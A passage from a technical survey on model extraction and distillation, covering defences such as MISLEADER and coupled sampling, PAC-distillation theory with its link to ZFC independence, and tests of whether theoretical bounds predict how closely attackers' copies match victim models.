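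Again, this result is about the worst victim in the class. Because every boundary in the class passes through the origin, an attacker who finds a shifted boundary can usually undo the defence by moving it back to the origin without changing its direction. The exceptions include victims that answer "yes" only in a region so thin that the shift hides it completely, which leaves the attacker with no boundary to move.

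The hate-speech experiment tested a version of this idea called Misleading Shift. The owner finds the most common class among the attacker's queries and adds a constant δ to the logarithm of its probability, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With δ = 2 and "normal" as the most common class, a comment to which the victim model assigns a 60% probability of being toxic is reported to the attacker as 17%. The copy trained on these answers gave nearly every comment the same label, so its F1 score, which is high only when a classifier finds most toxic comments with few false alarms, was close to zero. Three other defences, including random shuffling of the probabilities, gave little protection.

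That result depends on the attacker using the normal decision threshold. If the copy had learned the shifted probabilities accurately, lowering the threshold from 50% to 12% would undo a shift of 2. An attacker who suspected a shift and had a small set of labelled comments could find that threshold by trial and error. The experiment therefore shows only that the defence works against an attacker who trusts the answers.

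### Training a replacement that is hard to copy

Many defences treat unusual queries as suspicious and perturb only the answers to those, which fails if the attacker's queries look like everyone else's. *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids assuming that the attacker's queries are unusual by replacing the victim with a model that gives every user the same answers but is harder to learn from.

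They formulate the problem on two levels. On the inner level, an attacker trains a copy to match the replacement. On the outer level, the owner trains the replacement to agree with the original victim on normal data while making the best copy as bad as possible. The objective they use for training is

min over replacements, max over copies: E_P[L(victim, replacement)] − λ · E_Q[L(copy, replacement)]

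Here P is the distribution of the owner's data, Q is the query distribution, L is a loss measuring the difference between two models' outputs, and λ sets the weight on resisting extraction. Since the owner doesn't know Q, Cheng and colleagues simulate it by cropping, flipping, distorting and recolouring the training images. Training alternates between improving a simulated copy and adjusting the replacement, which is itself distilled from the victim. The final service averages the outputs of three such replacements with different architectures.

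Their first theorem concerns how well the owner can measure the objective. It assumes that the attacker's queries follow the same distribution as the owner's data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the best achievable value of the objective on n examples differs from its true value by at most

2B · (Rademacher complexity) + B√(ln(1/δ)/2n)

where B is the largest possible loss. For B = 1, 50,000 images and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 0.007. This bounds the error in estimating the defence's performance, but doesn't guarantee that the performance is good. The theorem would be equally true if every possible replacement were easy to copy. And if the networks can fit random labels, the complexity term makes the bound vacuous, as it does for the copy.

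The second theorem covers attackers who have no real images and query with synthetic ones. The copy's loss on real inputs differs from its loss on synthetic inputs by at most 2ρℓW. The constants ρ and ℓ limit how quickly the loss and the models' outputs can change. W is the Wasserstein distance between the two input distributions, which is the smallest average distance that one distribution's points would have to move to turn it into the other. Cheng and colleagues argue that their defence may increase W and so make copying harder. But 2ρℓW is only an upper limit, so a large W does not guarantee that the copy will do badly on real inputs. The theorem is more useful to the attacker than to the owner, because a small W does guarantee that success on synthetic inputs carries over to real ones.

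The measured results are stronger than the theory. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Cheng and colleagues ran two attacks with synthetic queries. One used the victim's full probabilities and 20 million queries, and the other used only its top answers and 8 million queries. The copies' accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Copy's architecture | Probabilities, undefended | Probabilities, defended | Top answers, undefended | Top answers, defended |
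|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 87.4 | 40.7 | 84.7 | 71.0 |
| MobileNetV2 | 75.2 | 39.8 | 79.3 | 67.5 |
| DenseNet121 | 73.9 | 31.7 | 68.9 | 60.4 |

The defence reduced the copy's accuracy by 35 to 47 points when the copy learned from probabilities, but by only 8 to 14 when it learned from top answers. An attacker who receives probabilities can keep only the top answer, so the smaller reductions better indicate how much the defence protects the owner. Against an attacker who queried with real images, the defence lowered the copy's accuracy from 85.4% to 54.9%.

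For honest users, the accuracy of the top answer rose slightly, from 94.9% to 95.5%, because an average of three models often beats one. This counters the objection that a defence always makes customers' predictions worse, though the owner has to run three models for every query. Cheng and colleagues measured customers' accuracy but not the quality of the probabilities, which matters to anyone who uses them to judge risk.

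A service deployed with MISLEADER is still a fixed function that gives consistent answers, so copying it is the same type of learning problem and the distillation bounds apply. The owner has chosen a function that is hard for the simulated copies to learn.

### Changing only the randomness

Image generators and language models usually use randomness to produce their outputs, so the owner can also control that randomness. Such a model can be written as x = G(q, ε), where x is the output, q is the prompt and ε is random noise. In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) leave G alone and change how the service picks ε.

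The defence targets an attacker who spreads queries over K accounts, with T queries each, because a single account making all the queries would be easy to detect. The service sorts prompts into buckets by meaning and counts how often each account has used each bucket. It then derives the random seed from the bucket and the count, so two accounts making their fifth request in the same bucket get the same noise. Within one account, every request gets a new seed, so each output follows the model's usual distribution and is independent of the account's other outputs.

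In the simplest case, a generator without prompts, all K accounts receive the same T outputs, so the attacker pays for KT samples but gets only T different ones. Diao and colleagues therefore replace KT with T in the usual Rademacher bound. With 50 accounts and 20,000 queries each, the sample shrinks from a million to 20,000. The bound becomes about seven times looser if its terms scale as one over the square root of the sample size. A looser upper bound doesn't by itself prove that a student model will be worse, but here the duplicates clearly give the attacker less information than distinct samples would.

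Prompts make the theory less useful. If the attacker's task involves N buckets, the corresponding theorem replaces KT with NT, so it predicts a disadvantage only if N is much smaller than K. It also adds terms for differences between prompts in the same bucket and for uneven use of the buckets. In the image experiment, Diao and colleagues used 50 accounts and grouped the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 250 buckets of four, so NT is five times KT. The term for uneven use alone comes to 0.58 for a loss between 0 and 1 at δ = 0.01. The theorem can't explain this experiment's results, but counting the seeds can. If each account spreads its 20,000 queries evenly, it uses each bucket 80 times, so all 50 accounts together see only 250 × 80 = 20,000 different seeds.

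Full coupling made the student's images much worse, raising their FID (a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better) from 8.5 to 29.8. When the service mixed 70% shared noise with 30% fresh noise and put 30% of prompts in random buckets, the FID rose only to 9.2. The protection therefore depends heavily on strong coupling and accurate sorting of prompts.

The language-model experiments used a large Qwen model as the teacher. Prompts in the same bucket shared a seed 70% of the time. The tests were GSM8K and MATH, which contain mathematics problems, and HumanEval, which tests programming. The students' scores, in per cent, were:

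| Test and student | Before training | Ordinary sampling | Coupled sampling | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6 | 73.4 | 62.7 | 64% |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 | 74% |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5 | 28.2 | 22.5 | 61% |
| MATH, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2 | 32.7 | 27.6 | 81% |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 72.0 | 65.2 | 56% |

The students still kept more than half of what they would have gained without the defence. An attacker could recover more by giving each account its own topics, so that similar prompts never reach the service from different accounts. Diao and colleagues acknowledge this tactic and consider the private bucket system hard to reverse-engineer, but they don't offer that as a security guarantee. The defence also can't be applied if the victim is a classifier or always picks its most likely output, since neither uses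 any randomness.

For an honest customer with one account, the service is statistically the same as before. People who legitimately use many accounts, such as academic evaluators, would see less varied outputs, so Diao and colleagues recommend giving them separate access without coupling. Another drawback is that, under full coupling, two customers who each send the same first request for a poem about autumn would receive the same poem, though they would notice only if they compared their outputs.

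### Defences on language models

In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) tested nine simpler defences that alter a language model's answers after it has written them. The teacher was Qwen3-14B and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on answers to 10,000 prompts covering mathematics, programming and general instructions. Three of the defences paraphrased the answers to different degrees. Three replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones. The last three shortened the answers, two by cutting them off at 512 or 1,024 tokens and one by removing the working and leaving only the final result.

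Without a defence, the student scored 67.8% on a set of 500 mathematics problems. It scored 69.4% after training on the most heavily paraphrased answers and 66.6% when 30% of the answers were wrong. Programming scores also barely changed. Across nine defences and three tests, the student kept at least 93% of its undefended score in every case but one.

This is roughly what we would expect from Wang and colleagues' theory, although their theorems don't cover language models. Paraphrasing treats each answer separately, and the wrong answers were scattered at random, much like independently flipped labels. In both cases the errors follow no common pattern that the student could learn. Diao and colleagues' method, which links the answers to each other, did reduce what students gained.

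However, Jiang's comparison omits the student's scores before training. The student was already a capable model, and if the teacher's answers taught it little, a defence had little to prevent. The teacher and student also come from the same family, which may make distillation easier. On the other hand, Jiang's attacker was naive, sending each prompt once and training on whatever came back. An attacker who checked answers with a calculator or ran the code could discard many of the wrong ones.

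The exception was removing the working from the answers, which cut the student's mathematics score to 31.4%. Jiang reports that training on these bare answers left the student substantially worse at mathematics than it had been before any training. But the defence also cut the service's own mathematics score from 78.4% to 12.6%. Paying customers therefore lost a larger share of the model's ability than the attacker did, and the student was better at mathematics than the defended service it had learned from.

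## The view that no single measure of difficulty can exist

The bounds described so far all rely on a number that measures how hard a copying problem is, such as the VC dimension of the copy's class or the supervision complexity of the answers. Boix-Adserà (2024) argues in *Towards a theory of model distillation* that no number like the VC dimension can measure difficulty for one version of distillation. If the same were true of extraction, owners could never have a general formula for how many answers they can safely sell.

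### Holding the model or seeing its answers

Boix-Adserà starts from PAC-learning ("probably approximately correct" learning), which means learning from random examples with the ε and δ guarantees used earlier. The unknown function belongs to a class F, and the learner has to choose a function from a second class, G. The guarantee has to hold for every function in F and every distribution of inputs. An attacker who copies a victim with random queries is a learner in this sense.

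PAC-distillation has the same goal, but the distiller also receives the teacher, for example as a file of weights. Only the distribution of inputs is unknown. The distiller draws n unlabelled inputs from this distribution and chooses a student from G.

A distiller can do anything that an attacker limited to random queries can. The distiller can run the teacher on the n inputs to get the answers the attacker would have received, then follow the attacker's method. Distillation therefore never needs more samples than copying from random queries.

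A model that is easy to distil can be hard to extract. Suppose the victim and the copy can each be any function that answers "yes" or "no" to each of a million equally common inputs. A distiller already has the teacher and can hand it over as the student without drawing a single sample. An attacker learns nothing about one input from the answers to others, so guesses will be wrong on about half the inputs not yet queried. The attacker therefore needs about 900,000 different queries to get the disagreement down to 5%. If there are infinitely many inputs, the distiller still needs no samples, but no number of queries is enough to guarantee the attacker a good copy of every victim.

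### Why 93 samples are enough

Boix-Adserà calls F perfectly distillable into G if a distiller with enough samples can reach any ε and δ above zero. If the inputs are countable, ln(1/δ)/ε samples, rounded up, are then always enough, regardless of the sizes of F and G.

The proof first shows that for every m, G contains a student that matches the teacher exactly on the first m inputs. Perfect distillation has to work for every distribution, including one that makes those m inputs equally likely and all others impossible. Under this distribution, a single mistake would cause a disagreement of 1/m. Some student in G must have a disagreement below 1/m, so it makes no mistakes on the first m inputs.

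The distiller now draws n samples, notes the highest input number among them, M, and chooses a student that matches the teacher on the first M inputs. This student can be wrong only on inputs numbered above M, so the distiller fails only if those inputs have total probability above ε. Let t be the highest number for which the inputs above t have total probability above ε. If the distiller fails, then all n samples were numbered t or lower. Each sample has a probability below 1 − ε of being numbered t or lower, so the probability that all n are is below (1 − ε)ⁿ. As in the proof for finite classes, this is at most δ once n reaches ln(1/δ)/ε.

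For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is 93 samples. The bound for learning from answers gave about 138,700 queries for a class of 2^10,000 functions, roughly 1,500 times as many. The distiller needs only the ln(1/δ)/ε part of that bound. The rest is for working out which function the victim computes, which the distiller already knows.

However, the 93 samples are unlabelled inputs, and an attacker pays for the teacher's answers. To choose the right student, the distiller may need answers to all of the first M inputs. If one of the 93 samples is the ten-millionth input, an attacker using the same method might have to buy ten million answers.

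### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem counts samples but not the computing time needed to find the student. Boix-Adserà studies computing time separately for two simple kinds of function. The first is a junta, a function of d yes-or-no features that depends on only k of them. Researchers believe that learning a junta from noisy random examples takes on the order of dᵏ operations, or ten billion for d = 100 and k = 5. Given a neural network that computes the junta, a distiller can find the relevant features and tabulate the function with a few hundred evaluations, ignoring constants. But this method uses only the network's answers to chosen inputs, so an attacker who can choose queries can use it too.

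The second kind is a decision tree, and here the weights do help. Extracting a small tree from a network with queries alone is NP-hard in general. Boix-Adserà instead assumes that a weighted sum of the network's internal activations can reproduce each intermediate step in the tree, such as "feature 3 is on and feature 8 is off". The distiller builds up possible steps one feature at a time, keeps those that the activations can reproduce, and assembles the best tree from them. In a test with 100 features and five random trees of depth five, the method recovered four trees almost perfectly and matched the fifth on 97% of inputs, while checking only about 0.02% of the possible steps. An attacker with black-box access can't use this method because it requires the activations.

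The theorem also excludes students that are too small to match the teacher. If the set of inputs is finite, perfect distillation requires G to contain the teacher, by the first step of the proof with m equal to the total number of inputs. Real services accept only finitely many inputs, because a digital image or a text of limited length can take only finitely many forms. For these services, the theorem covers only the case where the distiller could keep the teacher. It also doesn't cover a student class that grows as the permitted error shrinks.

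### When the student can't match the teacher

Agnostic distillation covers students that are too small to match the teacher. As in agnostic learning, the student's error only has to be within ε of that of the best function in G. A distiller can always run an ordinary learning algorithm, so a number of samples on the order of G's VC dimension divided by ε² is enough. Boix-Adserà shows that, in some cases, access to the teacher reduces this number by at most a constant factor.

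The example uses m pairs of inputs and a teacher that answers "no" to everything. Every student answers "yes" to exactly one input in each pair, and G contains a student for every combination of choices. Each student therefore makes m mistakes, and the best one makes them on the rarer input in each pair. The distiller knows all the teacher's answers in advance, but has to find out which inputs are rarer. This is like detecting a slight bias in each of m coins, so the number of samples grows with 1/ε².

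Boix-Adserà's lower bound is m/(20,000ε²) samples for any ε up to 0.01. With m = 1,000,000 pairs and ε = 0.01, that is 500,000 samples, and halving ε raises it to two million. The theorem states the bound for every δ up to 1/2, but the printed proof establishes it only for δ below about 1/70, which includes the δ = 0.01 used here.

In other cases, knowing the teacher helps a lot. If one student is wrong on inputs 1 and 2 and another is wrong on 1, 2 and 3, the distiller can discard the second student without knowing how common the inputs are. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's answers can't do this. The students left after all such eliminations form what Boix-Adserà calls the Pareto frontier. Describe each of them by the set of inputs on which it disagrees with the teacher, and let V be the VC dimension of these error patterns. A number of samples on the order of

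(V + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

is then enough for agnostic distillation. If G contains the teacher, every other student drops out and V is zero.

But V can be infinite when distillation needs no samples at all. Imagine three endless lists of inputs. For every non-empty finite set of inputs from the first list, G contains a student that is wrong on that set and on one input from the second list, which no other student gets wrong. G also contains, for each input in the third list, a student that is wrong on that input alone. No student's mistakes include all of another's, so the distiller can't discard any of them, and V is infinite. Yet the distiller can pick at random among the students for the first 2,000 inputs in the third list. At most 20 of those inputs can have a probability of 5% or more, so the chance of picking a bad student is at most 1%. (In Boix-Adserà's printed version of this example,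 the students don't have inputs of their own in the second list. Many of them can then be discarded, which leaves V at only 2, but the change made here restores the result.)

### A problem that the axioms of mathematics don't settle

One might naturally look for a better measure than V. Fan Chen and Sasha Rakhlin pointed out to Boix-Adserà that agnostic distillation is equivalent to a much broader problem, Vapnik's General Learning Setting. *Learning with Differential Privacy* (2015) describes a problem in this setting by its data, a set of hypotheses and a loss. The learner sees random data and looks for the hypothesis with the lowest expected loss. Classification, regression and clustering all fit this description.

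Agnostic distillation also fits this setting, with a loss of 1 when the student disagrees with the known teacher and 0 otherwise. Conversely, any problem in this setting whose losses are all 0 or 1 can be turned into agnostic distillation. The teacher answers "no" to everything, and each hypothesis is replaced by a student that answers "yes" exactly where that hypothesis has a loss of 1.

Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues (2017), in *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms*, found a problem of this type that ordinary mathematics can't resolve. In distillation terms, the teacher answers "yes" to every real number between 0 and 1, and each student answers "yes" only to some finite set of numbers. The inputs come from an unknown distribution over a countable set of numbers, meaning a set whose members can be labelled 1, 2, 3 and so on. The distiller wants a finite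 set that contains nearly all the probability.

If the inputs were whole numbers, the distiller could draw 93 samples and choose the student that answers "yes" to every number up to the largest one seen. This doesn't work for real numbers, because infinitely many of them lie below any positive number. A student that answers "yes" only to the sampled numbers doesn't work either, because if the distribution is uniform over a million numbers, 93 samples contain less than 0.01% of the probability.

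Whether another method works depends on how many real numbers there are. Infinite sets come in different sizes. The set of whole numbers has the smallest infinite size, and the set of real numbers is larger. The continuum hypothesis states that no size lies between these two. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of mathematics, known as ZFC, can neither prove nor disprove the hypothesis.

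If the hypothesis is true, the real numbers have an ordering, unrelated to the usual one, in which only countably many numbers come before any given number. Two points are then enough to summarise any sample. The first is the sample's last point in this ordering. All the other sample points are on the countable list of numbers before it, and the second is the one furthest down that list. The first point and everything on its list down to the second form a finite set that contains the whole sample.

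The distiller applies this rule to every pair of sampled points and combines the resulting sets. If one new input is added to the n samples, two of the n + 1 points are enough to recover all the others. The student can therefore miss the new input only if it is one of those two, which has a probability of at most 2/(n + 1). With 3,999 samples, the expected disagreement is at most 0.0005, so there is at most a 1% chance that the disagreement reaches 5%.

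The ZFC axioms are also consistent with there being infinitely many sizes of infinite set between the whole numbers and the real numbers. Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues prove that no number of samples is enough in that case, so ZFC can't determine whether this distillation problem has a solution.

### Why this rules out a VC-like dimension

The VC dimension can be checked from finite evidence. For example, three inputs and eight functions that label them in all possible ways are enough to show that it is at least 3. Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues call this property "finite character" and note that all the usual dimensions in learning theory have it.

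They then compare two models of set theory, which are mathematical universes that satisfy all the axioms. Both contain the same real numbers and the same finite sets of them, so any dimension of finite character has the same value in both. But the continuum hypothesis is true in one model and far from true in the other, and the problem is solvable in only one of them. No such dimension can therefore determine whether the problem is solvable.

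This argument works only if the two models of set theory share the same inputs and functions. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026), in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, point out that independence from the axioms isn't enough by itself, because moving to another model could also change the class of functions and hence its dimension. They prove a similar impossibility for learners that see only positive examples. In their problem, however, three combinatorial conditions determine what is learnable when the set of inputs is countable, and the impossibility appears only for much larger sets.

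Being independent of the axioms is also different from being impossible for a computer to decide. Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, reserves the word "undecidable" for the second. Both kinds of obstacle can arise in learning theory. *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) shows that even when a known dimension determines what is learnable, a class can be learnable but not provably so.

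### What the impossibility excludes

Taken literally, the claim that no measure of difficulty can exist is false, because the smallest number of samples that achieves some fixed ε and δ is itself a measure. Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues note that this number determines learnability for a wide family of classes, including the finite sets above, and that the number of points needed to summarise a sample does too. They rule out only a measure of finite character whose value always shows whether a class is learnable.

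Their theorem also doesn't rule out measures that describe the learning method instead of the class. According to *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (2012), stability under the replacement of one example characterises learnability in the General Learning Setting. But using this as a test requires finding a stable method or proving that none exists, which may be as hard as determining learnability directly. The theorem doesn't affect supervision complexity either, since that measure only provides an upper limit for one training method and isn't meant to determine what every method needs.

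The axioms matter only if the student class has infinite VC dimension, because finite VC dimension guarantees agnostic distillation. Students stored in a fixed number of bits form a finite class, which has finite VC dimension. If the number of possible inputs is also finite, the smallest sufficient sample size could be calculated in principle, though the calculation would be impractically long for a real network.

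Finally, the impossibility depends on restricting the student to G. If the distiller could choose any function, it could choose the teacher, which fits perfectly. Developers who distil their own models accept the restriction because they want a student that is cheaper to run or easier to interpret. An attacker often has no reason to keep the copy small, and can choose a larger one if the first fits badly.

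### Copying from answers alone

An attacker with random queries doesn't know the victim, so the worst case includes every victim consistent with the answers so far. This uncertainty makes copying harder than distillation but easier to characterise. For victims that answer "yes" or "no", the VC dimension still determines which classes are learnable. The class of finite sets of real numbers in the example has infinite VC dimension, so an attacker facing an unknown victim from that class would fail whichever model of set theory is correct.

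For victims with more than two but finitely many classes, a related quantity, the Natarajan dimension, plays the same role. The problem with the axioms can return if the set of possible answers is infinite. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra cite a proof that multiclass learnability can be independent of ZFC when the learner must choose from a fixed class.

Even in binary classification, the VC dimension doesn't always determine the exact number of queries. The usual agnostic bound allows for random labels, but an undefended classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies this case, in which the victim is a fixed function that may lie outside the copy's class. Some classes of VC dimension d still need on the order of d/ε² examples. The number can be much lower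 if the class has a finite diameter K, the largest number of inputs on which two of its functions differ, because the learner can then memorise many of the answers that matter.

For fixed d and δ, the number of examples needed in this case grows at most as K^(1/3)/ε, up to logarithmic factors. With d = 1, K = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, that is about 10,000 examples instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Image classifiers are unlikely to see this reduction, because two networks can differ on an enormous number of possible images.

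Most practical extraction falls under this second kind of theory, since the attacker sees only answers. PAC-distillation applies to developers who compress their own models, people who download public weights, and thieves who have stolen weights. It also approximates the case of an attacker who can query cheaply enough to collect a nearly complete record of the victim's answers. An owner deciding how many answers to sell usually faces an attacker with a limited budget, so the impossibility theorem is a smaller obstacle than the VC bounds, which are vacuous for large networks at realistic numbers of queries.

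### What theories for particular classes can offer

A theory doesn't have to cover every class to be useful. *Learning a Classifier when the Labeling Is Known* (Shalev Ben-David and Shai Ben-David, 2011) studied agnostic distillation with an unrestricted teacher before Boix-Adserà gave it that name. It proves that every learnable student class needs either no samples, a number that grows as 1/ε, or a number that grows at least as fast as 1/ε². A simple combinatorial property determines which of these applies. So once a class is known to be learnable, a finite check can show how the number of samples it needs grows, even though no such check can determine learnability for every class.

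An attacker may also know something about the victim. Hu and Peale (2022), in *Comparative Learning*, analyse a learner whose target comes from one class and who must do nearly as well as the best function in another. They define the mutual VC dimension as the size of the largest set of inputs that both classes can label in every possible way, and show that it tightly characterises the number of examples the learner needs.

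Suppose every possible victim can answer "yes" only to photographs of animals, and every available copy can answer "yes" only to photographs of vehicles. If each class can label an unlimited number of its own photographs in any way, both have infinite VC dimension. But no photograph can get both "yes" and "no" from both classes, so the mutual VC dimension is zero. A copy that always answers "no" is the best available for every victim, and the attacker needs no queries to find it.

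Real attackers more often know something about the inputs, for instance that customers will send ordinary photographs. The VC upper bounds still hold, but the lower bounds may not, because they rely on the worst-case distribution. Lechner and Ben-David (2023), in *Impossibility of Characterizing Distribution Learning*, prove that no dimension can characterise classification in general once the possible distributions are restricted, even if the labels are a fixed function of the inputs. The result therefore also applies to attackers who see only answers, and any advantage from knowing what the inputs look like has to be worked out separately for each family of distributions.

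## Do the bounds predict how well real copies do?

A bound could help a victim's owner by predicting the copy's disagreement with the victim roughly correctly, so that a predicted 10% is close to the real figure. It could also help by ranking victims correctly, so that the owner knows which of two models is easier to copy. A bound can rank victims correctly even if its predictions are far off, for example if it overestimates every victim's disagreement a thousandfold.

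### The size of the error

The two-class bound of Harutyunyan and colleagues is easy to evaluate. Take the earlier example of 10,000 queries, with a trace of 10,000 and a margin of 1, but allow a 5% chance of failure. If the answers have supervision complexity C, the copy's disagreement with the victim is at most

margin loss + (√C + 1)/50 + 0.058

If the copy fits the answers well enough for the margin loss to be zero, the bound depends only on C:

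| Supervision complexity | Upper limit on disagreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 400 | 48% |
| 2,120 | 100% |
| 2,500 | 108% |
| 10,000 | 208% |

For answers of +1 and −1, the complexity is at least 1 with this kernel, so the bound on disagreement is at least 10% even for the simplest victim. Once the complexity passes about 440, the bound exceeds 50%, the rate at which a coin flip disagrees with a two-class victim.

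The bound gets looser as the number of classes grows. With ten classes and 10,000 queries, the factor of 2 in the complexity term becomes 40 and the trace grows to 100,000. If the victim returns only top answers, coded as 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the rest, the complexity term is at least 2.5 even with the missing square root restored, so the bound is vacuous for every such victim.

The two-class bound can be vacuous for real networks too. In Harutyunyan and colleagues' two-class experiment, the initial complexity of the teacher's answers matched that of random labels, which makes the complexity term about 2 or more at a margin of 1. But the trained student had an error of about 27% and the teacher about 22%, so they disagreed on at most about 49% of the test images.

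Bounds calculated from a network's weights can be much further off. In *Generalization bounds via distillation*, Hsu, Ji and colleagues (2021) trained a small ResNet, a common type of image classifier, to a test error of 6.7% on CIFAR-10 and 0.8% on MNIST. The gap between training and test error was about 0.1, but standard techniques gave a bound of 10¹⁵. They then distilled the network into a second one that started as a duplicate of it. They trained the duplicate to match the original's outputs while penalising complexity, and doubled the penalty at each stage. The bound fell by a factor of roughly 10¹⁰, while the outputs hardly changed.

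That leaves a bound of around 100,000, which is still vacuous. Two networks that behave almost identically had bounds that differed by a factor of ten billion, so the larger bound mostly reflected how the network stored its function in its weights. An attacker who calculates such a bound for a copy may learn more about the training method than about the copy's error.

Hsu and colleagues also prove that the original network inherits a good bound from its simpler version. They start from a softened form of the earlier inequality v ≤ c + d:

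original's error ≤ 2 × (average distance between the two networks' outputs) + 2 × (average probability that the simpler network gives to wrong classes)

Measuring the distance doesn't require labels, so they estimate it on a large number of synthetic inputs. An owner can run both networks on these for little more than the cost of compute, while an attacker would have to pay for each of the victim's answers. The theory also has to guarantee that the synthetic inputs cover the real ones. For smooth distributions, the correction term in this guarantee shrinks at best like 1/n^(1/(d+2)), ignoring a logarithm, where n is the number of examples and d is the number of features. For 50,000 images with 3,072 features each, n^(1/(d+2)) is only 1.004, so the correction term has barely shrunk.

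Distillation did stop the bounds from penalising networks for being wide, a fault that matters for ranking. Hsu and colleagues trained six-layer networks with widths of 64, 256 and 1,024 on MNIST and divided each network's prediction margins by its bound. The resulting values differed between widths before distillation and were nearly the same afterwards.

### Which of two victims is easier to copy

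*MER-Inspector* tests ranking directly. Zhang, Hu and colleagues trained 16 architectures on each of five image datasets, giving 80 victims. Three of the four architecture families (ResNets, wide ResNets and DenseNets) are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. The fourth, LeViT, is based on the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The attacker copied each victim using the same architecture and the victim's own training images. The researchers measured risk by the copy's highest fidelity on test images.

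Pairing the victims within each dataset gives 600 pairs, or 1,200 when each pair also appears in reverse order. A small neural network learned from 80% of these to predict which victim was easier to copy, using the victims' accuracy, their model recovery complexity (the risk score derived from the extraction bound) or both. On the remaining 20%, it chose correctly this often:

| Pairs | Victim's accuracy | Recovery complexity | Both |
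|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 53.70% | 88.89% | 79.63% |
| Different families | 89.78% | 55.38% | 93.01% |
| All | 85.00% | 70.42% | 89.58% |

The theoretical score works well within a family but is little better than chance across families, while the reverse is true of accuracy. Using both gets 11 more of the 240 test pairs right than using accuracy alone, a gain of 4.58 percentage points.

These percentages may be too favourable. The same-family test has only 54 pairs, many of which share victims. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also don't say whether they kept each pair and its reversed copy on the same side of the split. If they didn't, the network could have seen many of the answers during training.

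However, the published scores allow a check that needs no training. Choosing the victim with the lower complexity is right for 114 of the 135 distinct same-family pairs, or 84%. Choosing the more accurate victim is right for 79, or 60% excluding three ties. Across families, the accuracy rule is right for 418 of 465 pairs, or 90%. The main pattern therefore isn't caused by the split.

The complexity score is also more informative than the network's shape. Among the ResNets and wide ResNets, 60 pairs differ only in depth or only in width. Choosing the network with lower complexity is right for 54 of these pairs, compared with 48 for choosing the shallower or wider one.

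Bounds based on counting functions make poor predictions on the same data. When the copy has the victim's architecture, these bounds predict that a victim with more parameters is harder to copy. But on all five datasets, each time Zhang, Hu and colleagues widened a wide ResNet without changing its depth, it became easier to copy. On CIFAR-10, the copy of the narrowest (1.1 million parameters) reached 86.0% fidelity, and the copy of the widest (17.2 million) reached 88.6%. Across all 16 architectures on that dataset, they found no clear relationship between parameter count and fidelity.

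### Why accuracy is a useful signal

The earlier inequality d ≤ v + c implies that two models that are both usually right must usually agree. On CIFAR-10, the smallest DenseNet had an error of 5.0% and its copy 11.3%, so they could disagree on at most 16.3% of images, and they disagreed on 10.9%. The smallest LeViT and its copy had errors of 18.6% and 29.0%, so they could disagree on up to 47.6%, and they disagreed on 28.2%. Victims in the same family often have accuracies less than a point apart, so this argument doesn't distinguish between them.

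The complexity score also mispredicts the comparison between families. One LeViT had the lowest score of all 16 victims on CIFAR-10, so it should have been the easiest to copy. Its copy reached only 73.5% fidelity, compared with 89.7% for the copy of a DenseNet with a higher score.

*Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025) compares victims built on foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad data, with victims built on smaller conventional networks. The foundation-model victims were more accurate, and their copies agreed with them more often. This is further evidence that more accurate victims are copied more closely, but similarity between the attacker's and victim's models may explain part of the effect, which was strongest when the attacker also used a foundation model.

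A more accurate victim isn't always easier to match, however. In the language-model experiments in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), the difference between the student's and teacher's probabilities grew as the teacher improved. That comparison holds the student fixed, whereas in *MER-Inspector* the copy changes with the victim. An owner therefore can't assume that a better model is easier for an attacker with limited resources to copy.

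### Weaker attackers and a defence

Zhang, Hu and colleagues reused their trained comparison network for attackers with less information. Some queried CIFAR-10 victims with images from CIFAR-100, a dataset with different classes, and some saw only top answers. Others had 20,000 queries and chose either the images the copy was least sure about or a set of images spread widely across the data. The network chose correctly in the following percentages of pairs:

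| Attack | Same family: accuracy | Same family: complexity | Different families: accuracy | Different families: complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 53.7 | 88.9 | 89.8 | 55.4 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 55.6 | 75.9 | 97.3 | 48.4 |
| Top answers only | 72.2 | 68.5 | 97.3 | 47.3 |
| 20,000 uncertain images | 64.8 | 72.2 | 99.5 | 47.3 |
| 20,000 spread-out images | 57.4 | 72.2 | 99.5 | 47.3 |

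Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe their score as independent of the attack, and each victim does have the same score in every row. But the order of the victims can change with the attack, and a fixed score can't reflect that. When the attacker saw only top answers, accuracy was a better guide than the score, even within families.

They also tested adversarial training, in which the owner trains the victim on images altered to cause mistakes. For three ResNets on CIFAR-10, the results were:

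| Victim | Training | Victim's accuracy | Copy's fidelity | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | Standard | 90.94% | 81.35% | 0.00353 |
| ResNet20 | Adversarial | 77.59% | 77.37% | 0.01418 |
| ResNet32 | Standard | 91.66% | 80.88% | 0.00405 |
| ResNet32 | Adversarial | 76.30% | 73.66% | 0.01500 |
| ResNet44 | Standard | 92.41% | 80.31% | 0.00736 |
| ResNet44 | Adversarial | 82.29% | 77.69% | 0.00994 |

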